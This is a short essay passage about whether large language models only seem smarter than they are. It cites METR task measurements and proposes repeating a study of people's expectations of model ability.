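He also argued that LLMs seem smarter than they are. The strong version of this argument, that they are good only for seeming smart, is no longer tenable. A model that completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks is useful, and the validity of a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on how it strikes a reader. He predicted that good measurement would show the recent progress to be an illusion, but measurements on METR's tasks did not show this.

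The weak version can still be true, because it compares how able models are with how able they appear, and both can increase. An LLM might complete 12-hour programming tasks while its users assume it could run the whole project, or prove a theorem while readers assume it could also have thought of the question. Researchers could test the weak version by repeating Vafa and colleagues' study of people's expectations, using the best work of current models.
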